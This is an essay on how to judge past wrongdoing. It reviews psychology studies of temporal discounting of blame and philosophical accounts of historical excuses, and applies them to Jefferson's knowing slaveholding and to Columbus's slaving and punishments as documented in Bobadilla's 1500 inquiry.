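Psychologists have tested whether people judge old wrongs more leniently. In two experiments, *The Temporal Discounting of Moral Judgments* varied the date of an act from the present day back to medieval times. The older the act was, the less blameworthy participants found the wrongdoer, and the less likely they were to say that their own moral standards applied. The decline was weaker for very harmful acts such as sexual assault. The second experiment also examined what participants believed a person of the time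 could have known. A revised version of the paper reports that beliefs about whether the wrongdoer knew the act was wrong partly explain whether people apply their current standards.

The anthropologist Daniel Fessler, of the University of California, Los Angeles, led a study of 237 adults in seven societies, reported in *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* (Fessler, Barrett and colleagues, 2015). His team interviewed people in five small communities in Ecuador, Bolivia, Fiji, Indonesia and Melanesia, a Ukrainian village, and two Californian cities that counted as one society. Participants heard seven stories, such as one about a man who stole a stranger's money and one about a man who beat his wife without provocation. They rated each act on a five-point scale from extremely bad to extremely good. They then rated it again, supposing that a local authority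 had said it was not bad, that it had happened long ago, or that it had happened far away.

In all seven societies, people rated the acts as less bad if they had happened long ago. An authority's approval had a clear effect in only four. The Ukrainian villagers changed their ratings a great deal and the Fijians only a little. Hardly anyone thought the acts acceptable to begin with, and people generally still thought them bad when they were set in the past.

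Jared Piazza and Paulo Sousa objected that only a minority of participants had softened their judgements. In *Moral parochialism misunderstood*, Fessler, Holbrook and colleagues (2016) reply that the changes were overwhelmingly towards leniency. For acts in the distant past, more than nine times as many participants became more lenient as became harsher. This is good evidence of a tendency, though not one that everybody has. In UCLA Health's *Moral judgments soften with time and distance, UCLA-led study shows*, Fessler said his team had found no "staunch universalists" anywhere. This may be true of whole societies, but many individuals gave the same rating regardless of when the act took place, and the 2016 reply allows that some people may be universalists.

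Holbrook, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Moral parochialism and causal appraisal of transgressive harm in Seoul and Los Angeles*, repeated the study with 52 people in Seoul and 69 in Los Angeles. They used six of the stories and a nine-point scale, on which 1 meant extremely bad:

| | Average rating, here and now | Average rating, long ago | Effect size (partial eta squared) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 1.98 | 2.31 | 0.28 |
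| Seoul | 2.01 | 2.64 | 0.34 |

Partial eta squared measures how much of the variation in ratings the change of date accounts for, after setting aside stable differences between people. Researchers conventionally call values above about 0.14 large. But the ratings moved by only a third of a point in Los Angeles and about six-tenths of a point in Seoul. The date had a consistent effect, but people still considered the acts very bad.

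### Whether people's reasons match the theories

Participants still called the old acts bad, which does not fit the idea that right and wrong are relative to a period. *Folk Moral Objectivism* likewise found that when people see an act as unjust, most treat it as wrong for everyone. The result closest to relativism is that some participants said their standards no longer applied to distant periods. Gaitán and Viciana (2018), in *Relativism of Distance*, link findings of this general kind to Williams. But Williams thought that people should stop judging acts that are distant enough, while on the whole people only judge them more mildly.

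Fricker's theory fits the results better. If people blame medieval wrongdoers less partly because they doubt that those wrongdoers knew better, they are reasoning much as she recommends. Her theory also fits the result for sexual assault if participants assume that people in any century could tell it was wrong. Harman and Arpaly would say instead that the attacker is to blame because he knew how much he was hurting his victim. The experiments do not show which explanation is correct. They also did not measure admiration, so they do not test Archer and Matheson's third reading.

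Ignorance is a less natural explanation of Fessler's results. Participants rated how bad the act was, not how much to blame the man, and few people can think that nobody long ago knew stealing was wrong. Participants may instead have been reporting what people at the time would have thought. Fessler and colleagues consider this unlikely, partly because the effect of time varied so much between stories. But it would vary if participants believed that people in the past were more tolerant of wife-beating than of theft, so the possibility remains.

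Circumstances do not seem to be the reason either. Participants in Seoul mostly attributed the acts to the man's situation and thought most people would have done the same, while those in Los Angeles mostly attributed them to the kind of person he was. Yet the two groups gave almost identical ratings of how bad the acts were in the here and now, and Holbrook and colleagues found no consistent link between blaming the situation and judging the act less wrong. People can apparently attribute a theft to circumstances and still think it just as bad.

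Fessler's own explanation is evolutionary. Condemning a neighbour can protect us and improve our reputation, which makes it worth risking a quarrel, but we gain little by condemning a stranger who died centuries ago. Natural selection would therefore have made us care less about remote wrongs. This is close to Williams's remark that judging remote societies has no connection with our concerns. But if Fessler is right, our leniency is a poor guide to what anyone deserves, because we would feel it even towards a long-dead thief who knew exactly what he was doing.

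## Thomas Jefferson and wrongdoing done knowingly

Thomas Jefferson, the third president of the United States, knew that slavery was wrong, whereas Fricker's schoolmaster saw nothing wrong with caning. Jefferson condemned slavery in writing for more than thirty years while he went on owning slaves.

In *Query XVIII*, a chapter of his 1780s book on Virginia, Jefferson called slavery despotism on one side and degrading submission on the other. He added, "I tremble for my country when I reflect that God is just." In 1786, ten years after he drafted the Declaration of Independence, he marvelled in *Extract from Thomas Jefferson to Jean Nicolas Démeunier* that a man could face prison or death for his own liberty and then inflict on others a bondage far worse than the one he had fought.

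Jefferson owned 607 people during his life, according to Monticello, the museum at his former plantation. He bought about 20 people and sold or gave away more than 100. He officially freed only seven, according to Monticello's *Jefferson and Slavery*. He died in 1826 owing more than $100,000, and his grandson advertised 130 people for sale.

Jefferson was ignorant in one respect, since he thought Black people were naturally inferior to whites. But this can't excuse his slaveholding. Owning people would be wrong even if they were less able, and Jefferson himself condemned slavery while holding that belief.

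### What two neighbours did

Robert Carter III inherited almost 300 enslaved people as a child. From 1782, Virginia allowed owners to free people by recording a witnessed document in the county court, though owners had to keep supporting those who were very young or over 45. The Bill of Rights Institute's *Robert Carter and Manumission* reports that nearly ten thousand people were freed in Virginia over the next decade. Carter, who had left the Anglican Church for the Baptists, wrote in 1788 that tolerating slavery showed "great depravity". In 1791 he filed a deed to free 452 people in stages, starting with fifteen the following January. He then freed people faster than he had promised, and offered them paid work or land to lease.

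Some of Carter's heirs challenged the deed, but a Virginia court upheld it in 1808, according to Colonial Williamsburg's *The Enslaved People of the Carter Household* (2021). The deed eventually freed more than 500 people. A Richmond newspaper had reported it within weeks, as Encyclopedia Virginia's *Virginia Gazette and General Advertiser (September 28, 1791)* records, so other planters could have learned that such a deed was possible.

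Edward Coles grew up on a plantation in the same range of hills as Monticello. Encyclopedia Virginia's *Edward Coles (1786–1868)* recounts that he inherited a dozen people in 1808 and hid his plan to free them until his family could no longer block the inheritance. An 1806 law required freed people to leave Virginia within a year. Coles decided to leave with them but took almost ten years to sell his plantation. In April 1819 he freed seventeen people on flatboats on the Ohio River, and later gave land to three families. He probably thought no better of Black people than Jefferson did, since he once described them as an "ignorant, immoral & degraded race".

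In his *Letter from Edward Coles to Thomas Jefferson (July 31, 1814)*, Coles, then secretary to President Madison, begged Jefferson to draw up a plan for gradual emancipation. Jefferson, who was 71, answered in his *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to Edward Coles (August 25, 1814)* that slavery was a "mortal reproach" to Virginians. He favoured freeing everyone born after a certain date, educating them and sending them abroad. But he said this was work for the young, offered his prayers, and advised Coles to keep his slaves and treat them well.

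Coles replied in *Letter from Edward Coles to Thomas Jefferson (September 26, 1814)* that the public would follow only people who had already earned its trust. He pointed out that Benjamin Franklin had done equally hard work at an older age than Jefferson.

Both men's circumstances differed somewhat from Jefferson's. Carter was one of the richest men in Virginia, and Coles freed far fewer people and had no wife or children when he did. But both had grown up on plantations, and both managed to act on a belief that Jefferson shared.

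### Weakness of will

Perhaps Jefferson believed he ought to free his slaves but could not bring himself to do it. That is an odd excuse, because even Rosen, who excuses the Hittite lord, thinks people can be to blame for wrongs they commit knowingly.

Weakness would excuse Jefferson only if it amounted to inability, like that of a man too terrified of water to jump in. It can be hard to tell whether someone was unable to resist a temptation or just didn't resist it. One test is whether other reasons could have moved the person to act differently. Jefferson freed seven people and sold others, so he was able to part with slaves when he had a reason he cared about.

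Weakness of will also fits a lapse, such as one drink too many, better than it fits decades of slaveholding. People who know they are weak can take precautions. Carter's deed would have suited a weak-willed man well, because Carter needed the resolve to sign it only once. After that he had a public timetable to keep to, and his heirs could not revoke the deed.

### The belief that nothing could be done

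Jefferson would probably have denied that he was weak. He usually said that he had no acceptable way to act. In the 1786 letter he argued that a failed attempt at emancipation would tighten the slaves' chains. He told Coles that people raised in slavery could not look after themselves, that the law did not let owners turn them loose, and that selling them would put them in the hands of masters he could not control. In his letter to John Holmes of April 22, 1820, he wrote that Virginians had "the wolf by the ear" and could neither hold him nor safely let him go.

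Some of this was reasonable. Coles also doubted that he could do anything to bring about emancipation in Virginia, but he concluded that he should free the people he owned, which he could do without persuading a legislature. The law made this harder but did not forbid it. When Coles left for Illinois, two elderly women stayed behind because other members of his family owned their husbands. Jefferson could fairly worry about separations like these after 1806, but for more than twenty years before that, the manumission law did not require freed people to leave the state. His fear of cruel masters is also hard to take at face value, since he sold people himself.

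Arpaly counts a factual belief like these as dishonest if the person would not have held it had he cared about the right things. Her example is Solomon, who grows up in a remote farming community and never has the chance to discuss science or philosophy with a woman. He may honestly believe that women are bad at abstract thinking. If he moves to a modern university, meets female professors and still believes it, he is prejudiced. Jefferson's position was closer to Solomon's at the university, because he worked every day with skilled Black people, and Carter's former slaves were earning wages elsewhere in Virginia.

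He also knew how people come to hold convenient beliefs. In 1805, in *Extract from Thomas Jefferson to William A. Burwell*, he described virtuous men who "persuade themselves" that slavery is not wrong or that it cannot be remedied. Others, he said, treated self-interest as morality, and the older he grew, the more of them he thought there were. Since he could see other men persuading themselves, he had good reason to check whether he was doing the same. If he nevertheless came to believe sincerely that he could do nothing, he may have been to blame for not checking, particularly after Coles had challenged him.

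Part of the belief may still have been honest, because freed people did face danger. A man Carter freed in 1796 was at sea with the British navy four years later, after a press gang or a similar group had seized him. But Jefferson could have asked the people he owned whether they wanted to take the risk.

### The cost of breaking with one's class

Coles wrote that his refusal to hold slaves was forcing him to leave his home state, "and with it all my relations and friends". The Bill of Rights Institute says that Carter's decision essentially ruined him financially. Jefferson had seen something similar early in his career, when he persuaded Colonel Bland, a senior member of the Virginia legislature, to propose some modest legal protections for slaves, and seconded the motion himself. Other members denounced Bland as an enemy of his country but treated Jefferson more gently.

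Losses like these can reduce blame without removing it. Imagine two slaveholders, Ames and Bell, who each own ten people, know that they ought to free them, and free no one. If Ames freed them, he would lose a little income, and his family would approve. If Bell did, he would lose his farm, and his family would never speak to him again.

Suppose we score sacrifices from 0 to 100, and anyone with decent concern for ten enslaved people would sacrifice up to 70 to free them. Ames could free them by sacrificing 10 but refuses, which shows that his concern falls short by more than 60. Bell would have to sacrifice 50, so his refusal shows a shortfall of more than 20. Both are to blame, but we have evidence of a much worse failing in Ames. If Bell had faced a sacrifice of 90, perhaps because a mob would have killed his children, he could have refused and still cared as much as he should, and he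 would then have a full excuse.

The numbers are invented, and they measure only what each refusal reveals. Bell may care no more about his slaves than Ames does, and we may be unable to tell because Bell had more to lose by doing right. In that case, the two men are equally to blame if blame depends only on quality of will. If blame also depends on having a fair opportunity to do right, Bell is still less to blame, because he would have had to give up more.

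The kind of loss also matters. Some of Bell's income comes from the work of people he has no right to own. Losing those profits should count for little, just as a thief is no less guilty because returning the money would leave him poor. Losing his family is different, because he was entitled to their company.

Jefferson had retired from office by 1814, so he had no career to protect. He told Holmes that giving up his human property would be a "bagatelle", a trifle, if it could bring about a general emancipation and the removal of those freed. If he meant it, money did not stop him from freeing the people he enslaved. If he was deceiving himself, he mainly feared losing the wealth he held in them, and that kind of loss excuses least. He would still have faced his neighbours' anger, which should reduce our blame somewhat.

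By 1826, Jefferson's debts may have prevented him from freeing most of his slaves in his will, as George Washington had in his. But he had 44 years to free them after Virginia's 1782 manumission law, and to the extent that his own spending caused the debts, he resembles the man who can't keep a promise because he set out late.

### Sins typical of a generation

People who forgive Jefferson often compare him with other planters, which is a lower standard than decent concern. Arpaly introduces this habit with the example of Noah, whom the Bible describes as blameless among his contemporaries. Because those contemporaries were terrible enough to bring on the flood, interpreters have long wondered how much of a compliment this was.

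Arpaly explained Vera's leniency towards her meat-eating friends with the idea that we compare people with a readily available replacement. That idea would also explain why we often excuse someone who commits a crime under a death threat. He may know that he is doing wrong and choose it with a clear mind, but very few people would rather die. In the Harry Potter books, the heroes tell a man who gave in to such a threat that he should have died instead. Arpaly thinks they can be so harsh because their circle expects people to die for the good.

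On this view, Jefferson's slaveholding counts little against him because most planters also held slaves, and his support for Bland's motion puts him ahead of them. But the result depends on whom we compare him with, and he looks bad beside Coles. Arpaly raises this problem herself with the example of a man who looks good as a father because he does more of the dull work of childcare than other fathers, but bad as a parent because he does much less than his wife.

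Even if we could agree on the comparison, it would have the strange consequence that every planter who kept his slaves made the others less blameworthy by lowering the average, although nothing changed for the people they enslaved. Bierson (2020), in *Judgment, Condemnation, and Historical Context*, draws a better lesson from the thought that most of us would have done the same, namely that we may be worse than we think, rather than that slaveholders were not so bad.

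Arpaly's other suggestion, that anger depends on surprise, may also explain why Jefferson makes people angrier than planters who never wrote about liberty. We expect more of the man who drafted the Declaration. If so, how angry we feel is a poor guide to how guilty he or his neighbours were.

### Fileva on people of mixed character

The philosopher Iskra Fileva wants a standard that does not depend on what most people did. According to CU Boulder's *How do we judge the long-dead?*, she rejects judging Jefferson by the accepted standards of his day, which he met, because we don't share those standards and people who met them may have been able to know better. She also rejects the idea that we have no standard for judging the dead, because we could not then say that Aristotle was a better man than Genghis Khan.

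She proposes that we first ask how well someone lived up to the best moral standard reasonably available to him, and then ask how good that standard was by our understanding of virtue. Aristotle may do well on the first question, so we hesitate to call him a terrible person. But the best standard available to him was so low that he can't be a moral example for us.

Jefferson does worse than Aristotle on the first question. The best standard available to him included freeing one's slaves, as Carter did, and Jefferson had stated much of the case for it himself. It seems right to fault him for falling short of that standard. But the proposal doesn't say how to reach an overall judgment of a man of mixed character, who held slaves and also worked for democracy and religious freedom. Fileva could say that we don't need an overall judgment, and that we can admire his work for religious freedom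 and condemn what he did at Monticello.

Another objection to the second part of Fileva's proposal is that it seems unfair to rate Aristotle lower because of when he was born if he did as well as anyone in his position could have. Fileva can answer that calling someone a poor example is different from blaming him. That is true, but it means that only the first part of her proposal concerns blame.

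### The plea that remains

Jefferson also described how slavery shapes slaveholders. In *Query XVIII* he wrote that children watch their parents rage at slaves and learn to do the same, and that a man "must be a prodigy" to keep his morals in these conditions. But he also cursed the statesman who allows such a system, so he did not think this excused everyone.

Upbringing alone cannot explain why Jefferson kept his slaves, since Carter and Coles, who freed theirs, had similar childhoods. Other causes may explain the difference. Carter had a religious conversion. Coles spent months discussing slavery with his college's president, a bishop who admitted that it "could not be justified on principle". Perhaps Jefferson would have freed his slaves too if he had had exactly Coles's brain and experiences.

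But this would also be true of a man with no excuse. Jefferson knew that slavery was wrong and was able to free people, and what he stood to lose by freeing them can reduce his blame but not remove it. To clear him completely, his defender has to argue that nobody deserves blame for actions that earlier causes fixed. If that is right, Coles deserves no credit for freeing seventeen people. The same argument would also excuse a shopper today who knows that forced labourers made a shirt, could easily afford another, and buys it anyway.

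## Columbus in the record of his own time

Columbus never admitted that he was doing wrong, so his excuses are harder to test than those of Jefferson, who wrote down what he thought of slavery. To find out what Columbus did and what he knew at the time, historians rely on his letters, royal orders, the testimony that an investigator collected against him in 1500, and a long history by Bartolomé de las Casas.

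Columbus settled on Hispaniola, the island that Haiti and the Dominican Republic now share, at the end of 1493 and governed it until August 1500. He was in Spain or at sea from March 1496 to August 1498, and his brother Bartholomew ruled in his place. *El Gobierno de Cristobal Colon, la Rebelion de Roldan y la pesquisa* (Amadeo Julian, 2015) cites the document of February 1496 that gave Bartholomew full powers, including the power to try and punish. A third brother, Diego, handled administration and seems rarely to have acted alone. The date of an act therefore matters in judging Columbus, though he chose Bartholomew as his deputy and kept relying on him after returning.

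Las Casas's account calls for some caution. He reached the island in 1502, after Columbus had lost his post, and wrote decades later as a campaigner for the islanders. He also tended to exaggerate numbers. But he copied out letters by Columbus that no longer survive, and he admired Columbus as God's chosen discoverer, so he had little reason to invent crimes by him. Other sources also support some of his shocking claims. He wrote that later slavers threw overboard a third or more of their captives, who had died of hunger and thirst. The historian Esteban Mira Caballos, in *El envío de indios americanos a la Península Ibérica*, cites a friar's letter of 1518 about a pilot who had lost 140 captives to thirst.

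### The slave shipments

Columbus took about ten islanders with him when he first returned to Spain in 1493, and six reached the court. The chronicler Gonzalo Fernández de Oviedo explained that they were to learn Spanish and become interpreters. But Columbus was already thinking of a slave trade. In the letter announcing his discoveries, which Macmillan reprints in translation, he promised the king and queen as many slaves as they asked for, "who will be taken from the idolaters".

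The first large shipment of captives left in February 1495, when four ships under Antonio de Torres sailed for Spain with about 500 people. Columbus's men had captured them while putting down resistance by the cacique, or chief, Guatiguaná. *Michele de Cuneo's Letter on the Second Voyage* gives an eyewitness account. Cuneo, a nobleman from near Genoa and probably a boyhood friend of Columbus, had joined the expedition as a volunteer. He wrote that the Spaniards rounded up some 1,600 people, loaded about 550 and let the settlers take as many of the rest as they wanted. About 200 died before the ships reached port, and the crew threw the bodies overboard. Cuneo also wrote that he beat and raped a captive woman whom Columbus had given him.

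Other totals are less certain. In *Derecho natural y evangelización*, the legal historian Luis Rojas Donat (1995) mentions 600 people seized with the cacique Caonabó and about 800 whom Columbus later loaded onto two ships. The first figure depends on Las Casas, and Rojas Donat cites no source for the second.

Columbus's plans are better documented. In a 1498 letter to the monarchs, which Las Casas copied, he proposed sending "in the name of the Holy Trinity" as many slaves as buyers would take. He had heard that 4,000 could be sold in Spain, and reckoned that even at a low price they would bring in 20 million maravedís (the Spanish unit of account), roughly ten times the cost of his first voyage. According to Las Casas, Columbus also wrote that he was not acting from greed, since the captives would learn Christianity and Spanish trades and then go home to teach others. It is hard to see how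 this would have worked, because buyers would have had to release the people they had paid for.

In *La vida en la colonia durante el virreinato colombino*, the Seville historian Consuelo Varela (2006) reports testimony that Columbus also gave settlers slaves instead of wages. About 300 of the captives he distributed went to Spain with returning colonists.

One witness, Rodrigo Manzorro, said that in 1499 Columbus took a cacique and more than 300 dependants to send to Castile as slaves, although an official had promised them safety in the king's name. By his account, they were not rebels or prisoners of war, so even the slaving rules of the time would not have covered their seizure. If this is true, Columbus broke a royal guarantee, but the accusation rests on Manzorro's word.

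### Tribute and forced labour

In 1495 Columbus imposed a tax on the Taíno people of Hispaniola. According to Las Casas and Columbus's son Ferdinand, everyone over fourteen in the gold-bearing districts had to fill a small brass bell with gold dust every three months. People elsewhere owed about 25 pounds of cotton. The island's rivers held little gold, and many people could not pay.

In Varela's account, caciques who paid the tribute kept fairly good relations with the Spaniards. People from communities that refused fled to the mountains, where Bartholomew hunted them with dogs in what she calls atrocious chases. He sent the survivors to Spain as slaves. While Columbus was away, Bartholomew also extended the tribute to the western region of Xaraguá and hanged three minor caciques after an alleged plot. The report of the hangings comes from Francisco Roldán, the chief magistrate, who was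 leading a revolt against Bartholomew and had reasons to make him look harsh.

In April 1494 Columbus gave one of his captains, Pedro Margarit, a written order to cut off the noses and ears of islanders who stole, since they could not hide the loss. Popular histories often add that he cut off the hands of people who missed their quota, but the evidence for this is thin.

Forced labour grew alongside the tribute. Columbus put islanders to work in the mines, and Rojas Donat thinks this turned their early friendliness into resistance. In 1498, under pressure from the settlers, he let individual Spaniards have groups of islanders to work for them. One witness in 1500 said that the Columbus brothers made porters walk 60 or 80 leagues from Xaraguá to Isabela, the first Spanish town, and sent them home with only the bread in their hands. He said most of them died on the way.

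### How many people died, and of what

Nobody counted the islanders before the Spaniards arrived, and estimates for Hispaniola in 1492 run from about 60,000 to nearly 8 million. The historian Charles Verlinden proposed the lowest figure, and Ángel Rosenblat suggested 100,000. The demographer Massimo Livi Bacci prefers 200,000 to 300,000. Las Casas wrote of three million or more. Sherburne Cook and Woodrow Borah reached the highest figure in 1971 by starting from a count that Bartholomew Columbus reportedly made in the 1490s and assuming that the population had already fallen steeply. Scholars who argue for low numbers distrust that count and ask how many people the villages and crops could have supported. A 2020 study of ancient DNA also supports a low figure, in the tens of thousands for Hispaniola and Puerto Rico together.

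When Spanish officials allotted the surviving islanders to settlers in 1514, they listed about 26,000. That means three-quarters of the people had gone in 22 years if Rosenblat is right, and more than 99 per cent if Cook and Borah are. Either loss would be a catastrophe, but the number of deaths for which people hold Columbus responsible differs by millions between the two estimates.

Many of those deaths came after his time. The first well-documented smallpox epidemic in the Caribbean began in 1518, twelve years after he died, although some historians suspect that influenza arrived with his second fleet. Nobody in the 1490s could have foreseen that European diseases would kill people who had no immunity to them. This ordinary ignorance of fact excuses Columbus for the epidemics as fully as it would excuse anyone.

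Besides disease, Rojas Donat attributes the islanders' decline to overwork, cruelty, mass suicide and a refusal to have children. The historian Andrés Reséndez argues that slavery, overwork and famine killed more Caribbean islanders before 1550 than disease did. These causes are difficult to separate, because hungry and exhausted people die more easily of infections, but Columbus could see the hunger and exhaustion for himself.

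### Bobadilla's inquiry

The inquiry that ended Columbus's rule began with his own complaint. Roldán had rebelled in 1497, and Columbus asked the monarchs for a trained judge. In March 1499 they told Francisco de Bobadilla, a knight of a military order, to find out who had risen against Columbus and punish them. Two months later they also made him governor. He landed at Santo Domingo on 23 August 1500 and learned that the Columbus brothers meant to hang five men they were holding there.

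Bobadilla took over the fortress, moved into Columbus's house and seized his gold and papers. He then questioned witnesses on three charges: whether Columbus had tried to resist him by force, whether Columbus had stopped islanders from becoming Christians, and how the brothers had administered justice. The second charge had to do with slavery. Christians could not lawfully enslave other Christians, so a governor who kept people unbaptised could go on selling them. Witnesses described islanders running to learn the Lord's Prayer when an interpreter struck a basin, but also a settler's Taíno partner who died without being able to receive baptism.

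In early October Bobadilla sent all three brothers to Spain in chains. His record of the inquiry was lost for centuries until Varela published a copy from the royal archive at Simancas in 2006. Notife's *Documentos sobre la conducta despótica de Colón* gives the number of witnesses as 23, while Julian's lists contain 22 names.

Several of them accused Columbus of dealing in slaves for himself. He took an islander from a settler named Rodrigo de Prado and sold her to Diego de Ávila for 60,000 maravedís. According to Varela, slaves on the island normally cost between 10,000 and 20,000. Mateo Valenciano said that whenever anybody had a good-looking girl or boy, Columbus would take the child and resell it to the highest bidder. Valenciano had lost two boys this way. He and Prado were complaining that Columbus had taken people they regarded as their own, not objecting to slavery itself.

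### The punishments of Spaniards

Most of the testimony about justice concerned what the brothers had done to Spaniards, often over food. The colony was starving. Manzorro said that more than fifty men had died of hunger at Isabela while the king's supplies rotted in the storehouse and officials threw them into the sea. Another witness reported watching people die because Columbus would not give them provisions, which he later sold at high prices.

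According to Francisco de Sesé, in 1494 Columbus had twelve or thirteen respectable men roped together by the neck and whipped through the streets. They had gone to the ships without his permission and traded a little gold for bacon, bread and wine. Two stewards, Vanegas and Gallego, were hanged for selling bread, although a magistrate thought the penalty too severe and refused to sign the sentence. Other witnesses said the real reason for Vanegas's hanging was that he had quarrelled with Diego. Miguel Muliart, who was married to the sister of Columbus's late wife, died after being tortured for translating a French friar's letter to the monarchs into Spanish. Julian, following the historian Juan Gil, holds that Columbus ordered the torture.

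In 2006 newspapers around the world printed the worst of these stories. Taipei Times (2006) reported that a man had his nose and ears cut off for stealing corn. This is broadly accurate, though the man, known as Luquitas, had taken a bushel or two of wheat because he was hungry. He was first sentenced to death, but the judges commuted the sentence after people pleaded for him. They had him mutilated, whipped, shackled and banished for life instead, and Varela adds that he became a slave. His alleged accomplice, Pedro Vello, was hanged.

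According to the same article, Columbus paraded women naked through the streets and sold them into slavery. This seems to merge two groups of people. Inés de Malaver, a Spaniard, was paraded naked on a donkey and whipped for falsely saying that she was pregnant. The woman sold for 60,000 maravedís was an islander.

The most famous story is that a woman lost her tongue for saying the Columbus family were weavers, and that Columbus congratulated Bartholomew on the punishment. The testimony conflicts. Some witnesses said Bartholomew punished Teresa de Baeza, who kept a brothel, because a woman he had slept with met another man there. One said Teresa had lied about being pregnant, a story others told about another woman, Inés. Only Rodrigo Pérez, who had been Columbus's own deputy for justice, said both women lost their tongues for mocking the family's origins. He also claimed to have read a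 letter in which Columbus told Bartholomew that anybody who spoke ill of them deserved death. A clerk noted in the margin that the other witnesses disagreed. A woman probably did have her tongue cut out, and the evidence points to Bartholomew, but Pérez is the only source for the letter of congratulation.

### How far to trust the witnesses

Pérez is an unreliable witness. He had helped run the system he described, and at first he refused to obey Bobadilla. Both Varela and Julian think he then turned on his old master to save himself. Another witness, Juan Vallés, was a prisoner in one of the brothers' fortresses when Bobadilla arrived. Before taking testimony, Bobadilla had cut the tax on gold and promised to pay overdue wages, making Columbus pay his share. This gave the settlers good reason to please Bobadilla.

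The document's first page is missing, and the copyist worked after November 1504, since he refers to Queen Isabella as dead. Isabel Aguirre, who transcribed it for Varela's book, is sure that the monarchs and their council read the findings. Julian finds no proof of this and thinks the copy is only an extract. The copy leaves out part of what Columbus said in his defence. His steward, Pedro de Terreros, and his chamberlain, Pedro de Salcedo, answered Bobadilla's question about armed resistance, but neither appears among the witnesses on justice.

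Some testimony helps Columbus, because it indicates that he sometimes treated an injury to the Taíno as an offence. Witnesses said that he had a settler named Montoya whipped for breaking the head of an islander who had helped him across a river. In another story, two hungry men killed a small dog, presumably one that belonged to islanders, and Columbus had one man flogged and the other put to death, a monstrous punishment. Varela suspects that the witnesses told these stories to damage him, since many settlers thought a governor should side with Spaniards.

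Las Casas read the inquiry and knew many of the witnesses for years. He wrote that God knows which accusations were true and why people made them, but he did not doubt that the brothers had been harsh and stingy with food. That seems a fair reading. One settler's story about one hanging may be false, but so many witnesses, including Columbus's chaplain, are unlikely to have invented the whole pattern. Historians hardly need the witnesses for the slave trade, because Columbus described it in his own letters.

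### Columbus's own defence

On his way back to Spain in 1500, Columbus wrote to a woman at court who had been Prince Juan's nurse. In *Letter from Christopher Columbus to Doña Juana de Torres*, he complained that people were judging him like the governor of Sicily or of some settled town, where a ruler could apply the law in full without ruining everything. He said they should judge him as a captain sent to "conquer a numerous and warlike people". This is an early version of the defense that critics ignore a man's circumstances.

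This argument has some merit. Columbus governed a few hundred sick and hungry settlers, some of them convicts. His own magistrate led a rebellion against him, and his supply ships came late. A governor in that position might reasonably punish mutiny more severely than one in Sicily. But whipping men for buying bacon did not help win a war, nor did reselling a settler's slave at a profit help keep order.

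The description of the Taíno is also suspicious. Seven years earlier, Columbus's *Santangel letter* had portrayed them as timid people without proper weapons. He could fairly reply that he had since learned more, because islanders had killed the garrison he left behind on his first voyage. But much of the later fighting followed from the tribute, the mines and the slave raids, so he was partly excusing himself with difficulties he had caused.

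### The law of slavery as he knew it

Slavery was an ordinary part of the world Columbus grew up in. Wealthy households in Genoa kept slaves, most of them bought by merchants around the Black Sea. Seville, Valencia and Lisbon had slave markets. Columbus had sailed to the Portuguese trading post at Elmina, in what is now Ghana. Rojas Donat thinks he simply copied the Portuguese system of coastal forts that traded in gold and people. On this account, it did not occur to him to ask whether the islanders should be free.

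Castilian law limited who could be enslaved. The *Siete Partidas*, Castile's medieval law code, recognised three kinds of slave: enemies of the faith captured in war, the children of slave mothers, and people who had sold themselves. The same code described slavery as contrary to natural reason. To enslave the Taíno legally, then, Columbus needed a just war, roughly one that a proper authority fought to answer a wrong.

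Churchmen disagreed about whether it was wrong to conquer non-Christians. One tradition, associated with the thirteenth-century cardinal Hostiensis, held that non-Christians had no right to rule themselves, so Christians could subdue them. Followers of Thomas Aquinas answered that people who had never been under Christian rule and had done Christians no harm had a right to their land and liberty. Rojas Donat explains that conquerors could evade this restriction by provoking peaceful people and then treating their resistance as grounds for a just war.

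Spaniards had already had this argument over the Canary Islands, which they were still conquering in the 1490s. Bishops there protested against slave raids on islanders who were peaceful or already converting, and popes took up some of their complaints. Columbus stopped in the Canaries on his way across the Atlantic. He knew the islands as a model for conquest and would have had some chance to hear that some people objected.

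### The Crown changes its mind

The monarchs had told Columbus before his second voyage to treat the islanders well and convert them. When the first large cargo of captives arrived, they gave two different orders within four days, and they went on changing course for years:

| Date | What the Crown ordered |
|---|---|
| 12 April 1495 | Sell the captives whom Torres has brought |
| 16 April 1495 | Wait until lawyers and theologians say whether the Crown can sell them with a good conscience |
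| 20 June 1500 | Free islanders sold in Andalusia and send them home with Bobadilla |
| 16 September 1501 | Take islanders away from individual settlers, and pay them for their work |
| 20 December 1503 | Let settlers have their compulsory labour again |

The letter of 16 April 1495 is perhaps the most important document for judging what Columbus could have known. The monarchs wanted to read his explanation of why he had taken these people prisoner, so they were applying the test of just war. No record of the experts' advice survives. The monarchs addressed the letter to Bishop Fonseca, who managed the business of the Indies, not to Columbus. But Columbus later spent about two years in Spain, much of it around the court, so it would be surprising if he never heard of the monarchs' doubts. After that visit, he proposed selling 4,000 people.

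Columbus's defenders can point out that the monarchs never clearly forbade him to enslave islanders. Las Casas reports that they told him to send to Castile any islanders he found guilty, presumably as slaves taken in a just war. The order of 1500 was narrow, too. It named 21 people in the custody of one official, Pedro de Torres, though Mira Caballos says that about 300 went home. In either case, it freed only recent arrivals. Las Casas wondered why the queen was so angry about these captives when she had done nothing for the earlier ones. He could only suppose that Columbus had persuaded her that the earlier ones were lawful prisoners of war. If so, her acquiescence does not excuse him, because it depended on what he had told her.

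Historians also disagree about why the Crown acted. Some credit Isabella's conscience. Rojas Donat accepts that she was devout but thinks the monarchs had practical reasons as well. Free subjects could pay tribute, and the Crown did not want colonists to become lords with land and people of their own.

The later orders support his doubts. In 1503 the Crown set up the system later known as the *encomienda*, under which islanders were legally free but had to work for the Spaniards to whom officials assigned them. On the same day it allowed colonists to bring islanders to Spain if a governor certified that they came willingly. Mira Caballos says this reopened the slave trade, because colonists faked the certificates or did without them.

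The monarchs released Columbus soon after he arrived in chains, and in September 1501 they told Bobadilla to return Columbus's property. They paid for a fourth voyage but never let him govern again. They had dismissed him because they had lost confidence in a governor who could not control his colony, not to punish him for slaving.

### What historians still dispute

Varela told journalists that Columbus's government was "a form of tyranny". In her essay she is more even-handed, and finds nobody in the colony likeable. The Columbus brothers thought the settlers were cheats and ruffians, and the settlers thought the brothers were bloodthirsty despots. She thinks the fault most of the witnesses saw in Columbus was greed. Julian is much more sceptical about the document, but he too thinks many of the punishments were disproportionate, and says that Columbus was trying to impose a system of exploitation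 by force.

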